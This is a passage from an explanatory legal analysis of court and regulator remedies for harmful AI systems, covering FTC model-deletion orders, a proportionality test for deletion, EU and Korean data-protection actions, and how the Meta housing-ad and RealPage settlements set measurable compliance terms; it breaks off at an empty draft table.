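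A better test is for an outside tester to submit pairs of applications that are identical except that one includes a dismissed case, and to compare the scores rather than the explanations. If the gap is still 25 points, the company hasn't repaired the fault. The tester should also keep the pairs secret, so that the company can't train the system to pass on those applications alone.

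## Deciding when a model must be deleted

A court or regulator may order a company to destroy its model if the company can't repair it or had no right to the data used to build it. Most experience with model deletion comes from the FTC, which first used the remedy in 2019 and obtains it mainly through settlements. In *The Deletion Remedy*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) found no statute or regulation written for model deletion and no court ruling on it.

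### The FTC's orders

Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, collected data on tens of millions of Facebook users after falsely telling users that it would not collect identifying information. It used the data to train algorithms for targeting political and commercial advertisements. The FTC ordered it to delete the data and any work product, including algorithms and equations, that originated "in whole or in part" from the data. Later deletion orders used similar wording.

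The table sets out the best-known orders. In each case the FTC made the allegations and the company usually settled without a trial.

| Case | Alleged wrong | What the company had to destroy | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica (2019) | Deceived Facebook users about collecting their data | The data and every algorithm derived from it | None |
| Everalbum (2021) | Misled users of a photo app about face recognition, and kept photos after they closed their accounts | The photos and the face-recognition models | None |
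| WW/Kurbo (2022) | Collected children's data through a weight-loss app without proper notice or parental consent | The data and the models built with it | $1.5m penalty |
| Amazon's Ring (2023) | Unlawfully reviewed videos from customers' home cameras | The videos and derived models, unless deletion was technically infeasible | $5.8m for refunds |
| Amazon's Alexa (2023) | Kept children's voice recordings and misled parents about deleting them | Data only, no existing models | $25m penalty |
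| Rite Aid (2024) | Used face recognition that wrongly identified customers as criminals | The images and the models derived from them | None |

Whether a company pays a penalty for a first violation depends on which law it broke, not on how serious the harm was. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel, lawyers who advise companies on such cases, explain that the FTC can't obtain a civil penalty for a first violation of the FTC Act, the general law against unfair and deceptive practices, but can for a first violation of the children's privacy law. WW therefore paid a penalty, while Everalbum, which had deceived its own customers, did not.

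Amazon kept the speech models it had already trained after the Alexa settlement, though commentators sometimes list the settlement among the deletion orders. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Algorithm disgorgement* describes an order to delete children's data, location data and other voice recordings. Wilf-Townsend adds that Amazon was barred from creating or improving models with information it should have deleted. This protects children when Amazon trains new models, but lets the company keep whatever it gained from earlier training.

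In 2019, the FTC was even gentler with large companies. It fined Google for collecting children's data on YouTube and settled with Facebook for $5 billion over privacy violations, but it let both keep the technology they had built. Commissioner Rohit Chopra dissented in the YouTube case, partly because the fine would not remove the value the data had added to YouTube's algorithm. When the FTC required Everalbum to give up its models in 2021, Chopra called the change "an important course correction."

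It is hard to judge how much these orders hurt the companies, because the FTC's complaints contain little detail about the models. Outsiders can't tell what the models had cost or how easily the companies replaced them. Gesser and colleagues do report that the early orders set short deadlines of 90 days or less.

### What deletion adds to a fine

The main argument for deleting a model is that erasing only the unlawful data lets the company keep the most valuable thing it made from that data. A company that collects photos to build a face-recognition product has little use for them once the product works. If the product earns $2 million a year, the company can erase the photos and keep earning that money, losing almost nothing until it wants to train another version. A large enough fine would also remove the gain, but someone would have to work out how large. Deletion takes away the model,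 so the FTC doesn't have to estimate its value.

Deleting a model can also stop harm that would otherwise continue. Researchers at Google extracted more than 10,000 verbatim passages of training text from a model behind ChatGPT, and some models have given out names and addresses in this way. Other models don't reveal their training data but use it to guess a stranger's health or sexual orientation, which can harm people whose data nobody collected. A single fine for collecting the data doesn't make this kind of use any less profitable, so the company can pay it and continue.

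The harm to victims is also hard to price. American courts often refuse to put a dollar value on a loss of privacy, and a claimant who can't show a loss may not be allowed to sue. Showing that a model poses a continuing risk gives the claimant a better chance of being allowed to sue, and they can ask for the model's deletion without pricing the harm.

The FTC had a more specific reason to favour deletion. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which the agency had used for decades to recover money for consumers, authorises only injunctions. Wilf-Townsend thinks the ruling doesn't affect deletion, because deletion concerns future use and isn't a payment. In a 2025 review for Jotwell, the law professor Margot Kaminski suggests that the commissioners who promoted deletion may have been building a replacement for the tool they had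 lost. That could explain why the FTC used deletion more often after 2021, but not why it started in 2019.

Deleting a model doesn't remove everything the company gained from it. The company keeps its past earnings, and its engineers keep what they learned. Before the deadline, the company can also use the model to make a successor, for example by generating ten million artificial faces and training a new model on them. The words "in whole or in part" should cover the successor, but they can be enforced only if someone finds out about it.

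### One unlawful record in a trillion

Wilf-Townsend's greatest worry comes from the same words. Read literally, they require deleting any model trained on even one unlawful item, whether or not the item made any difference. He calls this a "no bad bytes" rule.

Requiring developers to delete any model trained on unlawfully used data could have extreme results for language models. Developers measure training text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion of them. The complete works of Shakespeare come to about 1.18 million, or 0.000009% of that total. If it had been unlawful to train on Shakespeare, or even on a single 500-word blog post, OpenAI would have to delete GPT-4, even though the model could presumably write software and translate documents almost as well without that text.

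Ordinary disgorgement wouldn't require a developer to delete a model, although FTC officials have defended deletion as a form of disgorgement. Ordinary disgorgement takes the net profit attributable to the wrong, and the claimant must give the court a reasonable basis for estimating that profit. If a developer earned $1 billion from a model but only a few dollars of that were attributable to a blog post, it would have to surrender only those few dollars.

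An agency can choose not to seek absurd orders, but private claimants have less reason to hold back, and some have begun requesting deletion. In its copyright suit against OpenAI, the New York Times requested the destruction of all GPT models that incorporate its articles. In an early count, four of 16 copyright complaints against generative AI developers included similar requests. Suppose the blogger has lost $500 and has a 1% chance of getting a $1 billion model deleted. The developer's expected loss is $10 million, so it might pay the blogger thousands of times the actual loss to drop the claim. This is the same holdout problem as in Guidacres, but here any author on the internet could hold out.

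Under the Copyright Act, a court "may" order the destruction of articles used to make unlawful copies, but isn't required to. Judges apply the usual discretionary test for an injunction, which includes the public interest.

Wilf-Townsend doesn't think the FTC has misused the remedy so far. Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum had specialised models that seem to have got most of their value from the unlawful data. He worries that wording that suited those cases will be applied to much larger models.

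### Wilf-Townsend's test

A judge following Wilf-Townsend's proposal would start by roughly estimating the model's value and how much of it came from the unlawful data. If most of it did, deletion is probably appropriate and the judge may not need to go further. An agency should take more care than a private claimant not to destroy a useful model, because it can't easily undo a mistaken order by bargaining.

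If the data account for only a small part of the model's value, deletion needs another justification, such as the developer's *culpability*. A developer that knowingly broke the law or ignored repeated warnings has a weaker claim to a proportionate remedy than one that bought a dataset its supplier described as lawful, particularly since no buyer can check the origin of every item in a trillion-token collection.

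The judge then compares the *hardship* on each side. Wilf-Townsend borrows from cases about buildings that cross a boundary. If a landowner builds an office block 20 centimetres over the line, the neighbour is normally entitled to have the intrusion removed. But if the intrusion is small, removal would be very expensive and the builder didn't know the building crossed the line, courts usually let it stand and award damages instead. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, they replace a property rule with a liability rule. The comparison favours the neighbour from the start because the builder broke the law, so a modest difference in cost isn't enough to save the building.

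Other people's interests also count. A hospital may depend on the model, or thousands of people who aren't in court may be exposed to the same privacy violation as the claimant. Even if the claimant's loss is small, the total harm can be large if a million others have suffered the same loss.

Finally, the judge looks for *alternatives* that would end the harm at a lower cost, such as an output filter, further fine-tuning or, with the doubts already described, machine unlearning. Wilf-Townsend also suggests a compulsory licence, under which the developer would pay the owner each time the model produced something close enough to the owner's work. A high fee would give the developer a reason to reduce the copying, and the developer could choose how. But it is hard to decide what counts as close enough. If a text that is 90% identical triggers the fee, it is not obvious why one that is 80% identical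 shouldn't.

Kaminski objects that asking how much of a model's value comes from unlawful data brings back the valuation problem that deletion was supposed to avoid. A very rough estimate is enough when nearly all or almost none of the value comes from that data, but the objection is fair for cases in between. If a company fine-tunes a lawful general-purpose model on stolen medical records, for example, experts could argue for months about which part customers were paying for. A judge could sometimes avoid that argument by ordering the company to delete only the fine-tuned version.

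### Two invented models

Suppose a company trained a face-recognition model entirely on three million photos copied from a storage service that had promised its customers privacy. Training cost $200,000, and shops pay $2 million a year to use the model. The company could have licensed suitable photos for $1.5 million.

Nearly all of the model's value depends on the unlawful photos, so the test favours deletion at the first step. Deletion is also proportionate in practical terms, because to get back into business the company must spend $1.5 million on licences and $200,000 on training, the same as an honest competitor would have paid at the start. The company loses some sales while it rebuilds, but it keeps what it earned before the order, which the victims may want to claim separately. If a hospital uses the model to identify unconscious patients, the judge could delay the deletion by 60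 days so that the hospital can find another supplier, but the hospital's need would not justify refusing deletion altogether.

The other model is a large language model that cost $100 million to train on 10 trillion tokens, of which 0.01% were unlawful. The same share of the training cost is $10,000. But the unlawful text still amounts to a billion tokens, about 850 times the length of Shakespeare's complete works, and the percentage doesn't show what that text contains. Whether the model should be deleted depends on further facts.

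| Further facts | Probable result under the test |
|---|---|
| The text is old news articles from a supplier who promised they were lawful, and a filter stops the model from copying them | The developer keeps the model and pays for the articles |
| The text is confidential patient notes, which users can still extract despite filters | The developer stops public use, retrains without the notes and deletes the old model |
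| The developer knew the text was unlawful and hid it | Deletion becomes possible, though a payment well above the gain may be enough |
| The text came from two million people who lost $50 each | The combined loss is $100 million, so the training cost no longer settles the matter |
| The developer has published the model for anyone to download | Deletion removes the developer's copy and leaves everyone else's |

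The patient notes are the strongest case for deletion despite their tiny share. If people make a million attempts a year to extract the notes and a filter blocks 99.9% of them, 1,000 attempts still succeed. A judge could reasonably decide that preventing this is worth $100 million, or could first ask whether a better filter would reduce the number to almost zero. The same failure rate for the news articles would mean 1,000 unlicensed copies a year, which a licence fee could cover.

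Whatever test a court uses to decide on deletion, it usually can't eliminate every copy of a downloadable model, because its orders normally bind only the parties to the case. Wilf-Townsend gives the example of Meta's LLaMA, which people have copied millions of times. Ordering Meta to delete it would stop Meta from benefiting from its own copy but wouldn't remove the others. A judge might still want to order deletion if publishing the model had made the harm worse.

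### Unlawful data and harmful use

Rite Aid fits awkwardly into Wilf-Townsend's test because the main complaint concerned what the system did to shoppers. According to the published summary of Frazier and Lee (2026), on the AI law podcast *Scaling Laws*, the case was the point where deletion moved beyond unlawfully collected data. Christina Lee argues that the FTC has been using two distinct remedies that work the same way, a distinction set out in Kaminski's review.

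*Deletion for unlawful data* is meant to take away the benefit of using data unlawfully, so it can apply to a model that works perfectly and harms none of its users. *Deletion for harmful use* resembles a product recall, which can apply even if the manufacturer did nothing wrong. The regulator needs to show that the model repeatedly creates hazards in normal or foreseeable use.

The distinction affects what the company may do next. The face-recognition company can build an identical model from licensed photos, because the photos were the problem. If the tenant-scoring company deleted its model and trained an identical one, applicants with dismissed eviction cases would lose the same 25 points. An order based on harmful use must therefore specify what would make a new model acceptable. It may not need to require deletion, since recalls usually begin with warnings or repairs and become more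 severe only if those fail.

Either type of deletion can leave the wrongdoer unaffected. Suppose a data broker sells stolen photos to a developer who believes they are lawful. Deleting the model takes nothing from the broker, who has already been paid and can sell the same photos to someone else. When a model is deleted because of harmful use, the wrongdoer may be the customer. A shop whose guards search every child the system flags can switch to a different system and keep searching children.

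Deletion can also hurt people who had no part in the wrong, such as the users of the email-summarising tool in Lee's earlier example. Lee accepts this if the offence is egregious or the possible harm is very large, but doesn't think most cases are like that.

The Rite Aid order also required the company to tell third parties that had received its images to delete them and any models trained on them. This was sensible, but the instruction came from Rite Aid, so a recipient that ignored it would not automatically be in contempt of a court order that didn't name it.

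### Data-protection authorities outside the United States

European regulators have a clearer legal basis for ordering deletion. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets national authorities restrict or ban the processing of personal data and order its erasure. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings these authorities together, applied the rules to AI in Opinion 28/2024. If a developer trained a model unlawfully, an authority may fine the developer, limit its use of the data or order it to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If that isn't possible, the authority may order the erasure of the whole dataset or of the model itself. Every measure must be proportionate, so the Board already requires something like the inquiry that Wilf-Townsend wants American judges to adopt.

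The opinion also makes a great deal depend on whether personal data remain in the model. It counts a model as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it or obtain them through questions, using any means reasonably likely to be used. The Board distinguishes three situations:

- If personal data remain and the developer itself uses the model, the authority has to examine whether the unlawful training also makes that use unlawful.
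- If personal data remain and a different company uses the model, that company should have made an appropriate check of how the developer trained it. How thorough the check has to be depends on the risks.
- If the developer made the model truly anonymous before anyone used it, the unlawful training should not affect the lawfulness of later use.

The last rule could lead to a different result from an FTC order. Under the FTC's wording, the company would have to delete the hypothetical face-recognition model because of how it was made. In Europe, the company could argue that its later use of the model is a separate matter because nobody can recover a single photo from it. That would make it harder to argue for deletion, but the company would still have to justify scanning shoppers' faces, which is also processing of personal data, and it could still face sanctions for the original copying.

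South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, has gone further in practice. In January 2025 it ordered Alipay to destroy a model built with data on about 40 million users, which the mobile-payment company Kakao Pay had sent to Alipay without valid consent. The model, built for Apple, scored how likely a customer was to have too little money in their account when a payment fell due. The regulator also fined Kakao Pay just under 6 billion won.

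### The FTC's position in late 2026

A very similar case in the United States ended differently. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million user photos, with location and other data, to Clarifai, an AI company that makes face-recognition software and in which OkCupid's founders had invested. Clarifai's founder had asked for the photos, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. The FTC said that OkCupid had promised not to share data in this way, placed no restrictions on how Clarifai could use the photos, and later tried to conceal the sharing and obstruct the investigation.

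The FTC announced a settlement with OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas on 30 March 2026. The same day, Commissioner Mark Meador told a conference that data deletion and algorithm deletion "are viewed as the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*).

The settlement was consistent with that remark. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), as filed with the court, bars the companies from misrepresenting how they collect, use, share and delete personal data. They must submit a compliance report after the first year. For ten years they must create certain records and keep each one for five years. The order expires after 20 years. It doesn't require anyone to pay money, delete photos or destroy a model, and Clarifai isn't a party to it. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026),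 a law firm's summary, notes that many earlier privacy orders also required a continuing compliance programme or notice to the people affected.

Clarifai deleted the material anyway. It certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the photos, and nine days later it told the office of Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, that it had deleted any models trained on them. It also said it hadn't shared the data with third parties. The Next Web points out that Clarifai did not say how long it had used the models, so it may have benefited from them for years. The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing, and the order provides no way to check the deletion or to punish Clarifai if its statement is wrong.

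The FTC didn't give up its power to seek deletion in the OkCupid case. Meador called deletion an extreme remedy but didn't call it unlawful. Still, the agency's wider policy also suggests a reluctance to seek it. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the FTC to review its orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation." In December 2025 the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce consumer reviews, because the original complaint hadn't described a violation of the law.

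DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, concluded in August that the FTC now focuses on companies that deceive customers about AI products and avoids restricting the technology itself. The Rytr order banned a type of service and didn't require the company to destroy a model, so it is only indirect evidence about deletion. Cancelling an old deletion order would rarely help a company much if it had already destroyed the model.

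The agency also still lacks the main alternative, a power to recover money for consumers and make wrongdoers return their profits. In *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), given to a Senate committee in April, the FTC accepts that the Supreme Court was right about section 13(b) and asks Congress for this new power. Until Congress grants it, a company in OkCupid's position faces no fine the first time it breaks a privacy promise, and the company that received the data may keep a model built from it unless it chooses to delete the model, as Clarifai did.

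## Writing an order whose results can be measured

Suppose a judge orders the tenant-scoring company to "stop treating dismissed eviction cases unfairly". The company could cut the deduction from 25 points to 21 and call that fair. An applicant with one dismissed case would then score 59 and still miss the threshold of 60. American judges aren't supposed to issue orders this vague, because the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure require an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what it forbids or requires. A better order would include a measurable test of whether the company has complied.

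### Inputs, processes and results

An order can control what goes into a system, how the company manages it, or what comes out.

| Kind of term | Version for the tenant score | How an inspector checks it | How the company could comply and leave people worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule on inputs | Don't give the model any case that a court dismissed | Read the code and the logged inputs | A retrained model uses previous addresses as a substitute |
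| Required process | Test the score for errors every three months and send the regulator a signed report | Read the reports | The tests find the fault and nobody repairs it |
| Required result | Dismissed cases may change the recommendation for at most 0.5% of the people who have one | Rerun the scores without those cases | The company rejects nearly everyone, so dismissed cases make no difference |

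Input rules are usually the easiest to check, and they suit cases where the wrong is the use of something, such as a competitor's secrets. A required process is useful when nobody yet knows what a good result would look like. A required result comes closest to what the victims care about, but somebody has to choose the number, and the company will aim at it.

Restricting a system's inputs may not remove bias from its results, as Facebook's advertising system shows. Facebook had a tool that found users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers. After a 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil-rights group, it offered housing advertisers a version that ignored traits such as age and sex. Researchers who tested this version found that its audiences were still demographically skewed, according to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's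 Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025). The next settlement, in 2022, ended the use of that tool for housing advertisements and required a measurable result.

### Precision for machines

Lemley and Casey argue that a court must draft an injunction with extreme foresight and precision to make a machine do what the court wants and nothing else. A clerk told to ignore dismissed cases would probably also ignore a case that the landlord withdrew, because the purpose is obvious. Software might look only for the word "dismissed" in the court's records, so if one county records withdrawn cases as "nonsuits", the model would keep deducting 25 points for them. The order could instead cover every case that didn't end in a judgment against the applicant.

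An order can also be precise about the wrong thing. If it forbids "the 25-point deduction in version 3", the company can comply by releasing version 4 with a 24-point deduction. An order is generally safer if it defines the people and the result exactly and lets the engineers choose the method.

The music publishers in *Concord v. Anthropic* had trouble defining what the order they wanted would cover. They accused Anthropic of training its Claude models on copyrighted song lyrics and asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order lasting until the court decides the case. Anthropic had already agreed to keep its filters against reproducing lyrics and to apply them to new models, so the remaining dispute was about training. In March 2025 the judge refused to ban the use of the publishers' lyrics in training. The lawsuit listed about 500 songs, but the requested order also covered the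 rest of the publishers' growing catalogues, and the judge doubted that a court could manage or enforce it. The publishers also hadn't shown that they would suffer harm that money couldn't repair.

A list of songs would have solved only part of the drafting problem. Lyrics appear on fan sites, in reviews and in forum posts, often with mistakes. An engineer who has to remove lyrics needs to know whether to remove two quoted lines, or a whole song with every tenth word wrong. Even with a perfect list, the publishers might still have lost on the second ground.

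### The Meta settlement

The best-documented order that requires a result is the settlement in *United States v. Meta*. The government sued Facebook's owner in June 2022, alleging that its algorithms relied partly on protected characteristics such as race and sex to choose which users saw housing advertisements. A landlord who asked for a broad audience could still reach a skewed one, because the system showed the advertisement to the people it predicted were most likely to respond.

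The court approved the settlement six days later. Meta's penalty of $115,054 was the maximum under the Fair Housing Act at the time, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms* case page. The company also agreed to develop a Variance Reduction System for housing advertisements. The two sides agreed on the system's numerical targets only in January 2023, after Meta had built it. They could therefore base the targets on an existing system, but Meta had agreed to the settlement before anyone knew how demanding it would be.

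The system works by changing bids. Whenever Meta can show a user an advertisement, it holds an automatic auction and gives each candidate a total value:

total value = bid × estimated chance that the user responds + quality score

Suppose a housing advertisement has a bid of 2, a 3% chance of a response and a quality score of 0.01. Its total value is 2 × 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.07, so it loses to a rival with a total value of 0.08. If men have seen too little of the advertisement, the system may multiply the bid by 1.5 for a likely male viewer. The total value then rises to 0.10 and the advertisement wins. The system can also lower bids for a group that has seen too much of the advertisement. The advertiser never learns about these adjustments.

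The settlement measures success in *impressions*, meaning the number of times Meta shows an advertisement. The eligible audience consists of the users who fit the advertiser's criteria and have recently seen any advertisement on Meta. A group's *eligible share* is its share of all the impressions that this audience received from all advertisers over the previous 30 days. Its *delivered share* is its share of the impressions of the housing advertisement itself. The variance is

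variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible share − delivered share|

If the eligible audience is 50% men and 50% women, and Meta delivers 40% of the impressions to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%. For an advertisement with 1,000 impressions, Meta would have to move 100 of them from women to men to match the eligible audience.

For race, the formula uses four groups: African American, Hispanic, white and other. Meta doesn't ask users for their race, so it estimates race from surname and ZIP code.

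The formula treats a ten-point gap the same way whatever the size of the group. If Black users have an eligible share of 10% and an advertisement reaches none of them, the other groups' shares rise by ten points in total and the variance is only 10%. That advertisement would meet the looser of the settlement's two thresholds. A drafter could prevent this by adding a minimum for each group, such as 80% of its eligible share.

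### What the reviews measured

The settlement sets targets for *coverage*, the percentage of housing advertisements whose variance is at most 10% or at most 5% over a reporting period of about four months. Not every advertisement has to pass. Guidehouse, a consulting firm, reviews the figures. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, and the Justice Department accepted it. The table combines Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), which covers the first period, with its 2024 report of the same title, which covers September to December 2023. Both sets of figures are for advertisements with at least 300 impressions.

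| Measure | Target, January to April 2023 | Result | Target, September to December 2023 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance at most 10% | 80.6% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 93.8% |
| Sex, variance at most 5% | 68.5% | 78.1% | 78.3% | 83.8% |
| Estimated race, variance at most 10% | 69.7% | 75.6% | 80.1% | 81.3% |
| Estimated race, variance at most 5% | 48.5% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 58.8% |

Meta also met the separate targets for advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions. At the end of 2023, 82.3% of these advertisements were within 10% on estimated race, against a target of 81.0%.

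Raising the targets in stages seems to have worked, since every result improved during the year. But the margin over the target for race at the 10% threshold shrank from 5.9 points to 1.2, roughly as Cooter's account of sanctions would predict. A drafter should therefore set the target at the level the victims need, because the company may do no more than meet it.

Guidehouse recalculated the variance from totals that Meta supplied for each advertisement, and its coverage figures matched Meta's exactly. This confirms Meta's arithmetic, but not that Meta counted the impressions correctly. Guidehouse also created artificial users and advertisements and compared Meta's processing of them with its own, which is a better test of the method. Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse didn't run test advertisements on the real platform and had no information about costs.

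The artificial data showed how much privacy protection can distort a measurement. Meta adds random noise to its figures to prevent anyone from working out the estimated race of individual users. In the first review, Guidehouse had Meta process the same data 30 times. The average variance was 6.7% with the noise and 5.0% without it. Coverage at the 5% threshold was 32.9% with the noise and 54.2% without it. Across the runs, one advertisement's measured variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3%, although its delivery had not changed.

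Meta says the noise tends to make its results look worse, so the noise can't explain how the company meets the targets. Guidehouse accepted this after seeing Meta's analysis. The explanation is plausible for an average over many advertisements, but a single advertiser could learn very little from such a figure about whether its own campaign had been fair.

The later review found that some of the user samples Meta uses to estimate the eligible audience were too small because of a software fault. In the five weeks for which Meta had data, only about 73% of the samples contained as many users as Meta had requested. Guidehouse calculated how much this could have inflated coverage and concluded that Meta would have met every target anyway. But the margin was 1.2 points, so a somewhat worse fault could have left compliance in doubt.

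### Paired advertisements

The reviews compared Meta's results with its targets, so they don't isolate the system's effect. Imana and colleagues tried to measure it from outside Meta by running each advertisement twice, once with the system and once without.

The researchers couldn't switch the system off for a real housing advertisement without breaking Meta's rules. So they used six advertisements for other things, including a hair product, golf, two universities and financial services, and labelled one copy of each as housing to switch the system on. Each copy ran for 24 hours with a budget of $20 and averaged about 1,500 impressions. The researchers built the audiences from North Carolina voter records, with 30,000 people in each and equal numbers of Black and white men and women. Six advertisements, three pairs of audiences and separate tests for race and gender gave 36 pairs of copies.

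| Measure | Without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Variance by race | Above 10% in all 18 pairs | Below 10% in all 18, and below 5% in 15 |
| Variance by gender | Already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs | Lower still in some pairs |
| People reached | Baseline | 9.82% fewer on average |
| Cost of reaching 1,000 people | Baseline | 12.02% higher on average |

The system clearly achieved what the settlement measured, but it also reduced the number of people who saw an advertisement for the same money. If the average reduction applied to a housing advertisement that would otherwise have reached 1,000 people, about 98 fewer people would see it.

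The evidence on race is stronger than it might first seem. The researchers couldn't see the eligible shares that Meta used, so they estimated them by averaging the delivered shares of the advertisements with the system on. This is partly circular, because those advertisements will be close to their own average. But the estimate, 42% Black and 58% white, almost matches the 43% and 57% they found among the people on their lists who had Meta accounts.

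The figures for reach and cost are a less certain guide to real housing advertisements. The budgets were tiny, the products were different and all the audiences came from one state. The two copies ran on separate audiences to stop them from bidding against each other, so they may have faced different competition. The housing label might conceivably have affected delivery in other ways. Running the tests on several audiences reduces the problem of different competition but not the others.

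Imana and colleagues then tried a much simpler alternative. They divided a $20 budget into four equal parts and ran separate $5 campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the vast majority of 36 comparisons with Meta's system, splitting the budget reached more people in each group they examined, at a lower cost per person. The researchers acknowledge that equal budgets don't guarantee equal impressions, so someone would still have to check the variance. Housing advertisers couldn't split the budget this way themselves, because the settlement bars Meta from letting them target people by protected characteristics. Meta would have to do it for them, using the estimates of race it already uses.

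### Three gaps in the target

Imana and colleagues recommend counting an advertisement's *reach*, the number of different people who see it, instead of its impressions, the number of times it is shown. In their example, an apartment advertisement appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to the same woman. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, the variance calculated from impressions is zero, although 100 men and only one woman have seen the advertisement.

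The coverage figure gives an advertisement with just over 1,000 impressions the same weight as one with a million. Meta must keep 81% of the advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions within 10% on race, so it can let the other 19% fail, even if they are the largest.

To see how much this could matter, the researchers examined nearly 33,000 political advertisements on Meta, with 1.3 billion impressions in total. Leaving out the largest 19% of advertisements would have excluded 78.9% of the impressions, compared with about 19% for a random selection of the same size. Housing advertisements may have a different distribution, and the researchers don't claim that Meta has exploited the gap. They propose setting separate targets for small and large advertisers and having the reviewer check which advertisements fail.

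Suppose an advertisement reaches 600 women and 400 men, when half the eligible audience are men. Meta could remove the variance by showing the ad to 100 more men and 100 fewer women. It could also do so by showing the ad to 200 fewer women and no more men, which would reduce access without helping anyone.

Researchers call this *levelling down*, and some occurred in the experiment. In four of the six pairs with the hair-product advertisement, the system reduced the number of people reached in both compared groups. In another pair, one group lost a good deal of exposure without a corresponding gain for the other. Six pairs with one product can't establish how common this is, but they show that the settlement permits it. A rule that total reach must not fall would have prohibited it.

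### When oversight was due to end

When it announced the targets, the Justice Department said the court's oversight would end on 27 June 2026. Unless the court extended the settlement, Meta has not had to meet the targets or submit to reviews since then. The Fair Housing Act still applies, but a new plaintiff would have to prove a violation, which is much harder than showing that Meta missed a target.

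Advertisements for jobs and credit give the best clue to how the system performs without binding targets. Meta voluntarily extended the system to these in 2023 and has described it as the same framework. Imana and colleagues ran the hair-product advertisement under each label. With the housing label, 43% to 44% of the impressions went to Black users, close to the estimated eligible share of 42%. With the employment or credit label, the figure was 55% to 60%, not far below the 60% to 65% without the system. A test of one product on three audiences is weak evidence about jobs and credit in general, but it suggests that the binding targets had an effect that a voluntary promise to use the system did not.

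### The RealPage decree

RealPage, whose tenant screening was discussed earlier, also sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The government alleged that this software used confidential information from competing landlords, such as the rents in signed leases, and helped them align their prices. The consent decree that settled the case relies mainly on input rules.

The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) separates two stages of RealPage's pricing software. At *runtime*, when the software produces a price for a particular building, RealPage may not use nonpublic data from buildings with other owners, apart from narrow exceptions. For instance, if a building has less than two years of its own records and its owner has no comparable building, RealPage may use data from a building in another metropolitan area. During *training*, RealPage may use other landlords' data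 only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from an active lease. RealPage had 180 days to stop using models that broke these rules and to retrain them where needed.

The rule about active leases could have caused repeated disputes, because some leases last longer than a year or get renewed. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the terms, only about 7% of leases run for more than 12 months, so the parties agreed that lease data at least 16 months old would not count as coming from an active lease. An inspector can check the date of a database backup instead of investigating every tenancy.

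Other terms deal with the software's design. The government had alleged that the software let recommended rents rise above a market ceiling but not fall below a market floor. RealPage must now let landlords set limits that allow rents to go as far below the floor as above the ceiling. It also must not reward landlords for accepting a recommendation.

A monitor selected by the government and paid by RealPage will serve for three years, with a possible 18-month extension. The monitor can inspect the code and obtain documents showing how RealPage trains its models and how the software sets prices. Meta gave Guidehouse considerably less access. But the RealPage monitor's reports go to the government and are generally confidential, whereas the Justice Department published Guidehouse's.

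The decree has no target for rents, which is understandable because nobody can observe what rents would have been in a competitive market. But without a target, RealPage could obey every rule while rents stayed where they were. The decree still lets the software use public asking prices, and landlords who react to the same prices through the same software could continue to move their rents together. The decree partly allows for this by letting the government reopen the case within five years if it shows a reasonable probability that the decree has not fully redressed the alleged violations.

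The drafters also planned for ambiguous wording. Courts are usually reluctant to punish someone for contempt of an ambiguous order. RealPage agreed that a court may enforce any sufficiently specific and detailed term, even if its wording could be read in more than one way. It also agreed that the government need only prove that a violation more likely than not occurred. These clauses are useful when engineers will keep changing the product for years after the order is written.

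A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The government had received eight public comments and stood by the terms (Federal Register, 2026, *Response of Plaintiff United States to Public Comments*). The decree lasts seven years from its entry, though the government can end it after four. RealPage admits no wrongdoing under the decree. WSOC-TV in Charlotte confirmed that North Carolina's own case was continuing. RealPage has argued that the federal deal leaves the states with nothing to sue over, which the states dispute (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). The money for renters comes from separate class settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

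RealPage presented the decree as largely an endorsement of changes it had already made or planned. The government's explanation is at least partly consistent with that, because it says RealPage must retrain its models "should it be necessary". If RealPage is right, the 36-page decree changed less when it took effect than its length suggests. It would still have some value, because RealPage could have reversed voluntary changes at any time but can't reverse these for several years without risking contempt of court.

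The decree also affects deployers. In July 2026 the government proposed a judgment for Willow Bridge, a property manager it had sued in the same case. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) lets Willow Bridge use any pricing software that complies with the RealPage decree. For software from another company, Willow Bridge must have the seller certify that the product meets the required standards. The government therefore doesn't have to write new technical rules for each landlord, but any loophole in the RealPage decree would also apply to Willow Bridge.

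### Draft terms for the tenant score

Suppose 4,000 of the 100,000 people the tenant-scoring company scores each year have a dismissed case, including the 3,000 it wrongly rejects for that reason. An order could set a rule for the inputs the company uses and also require certain results.

| Term | Draft |
|---|---|
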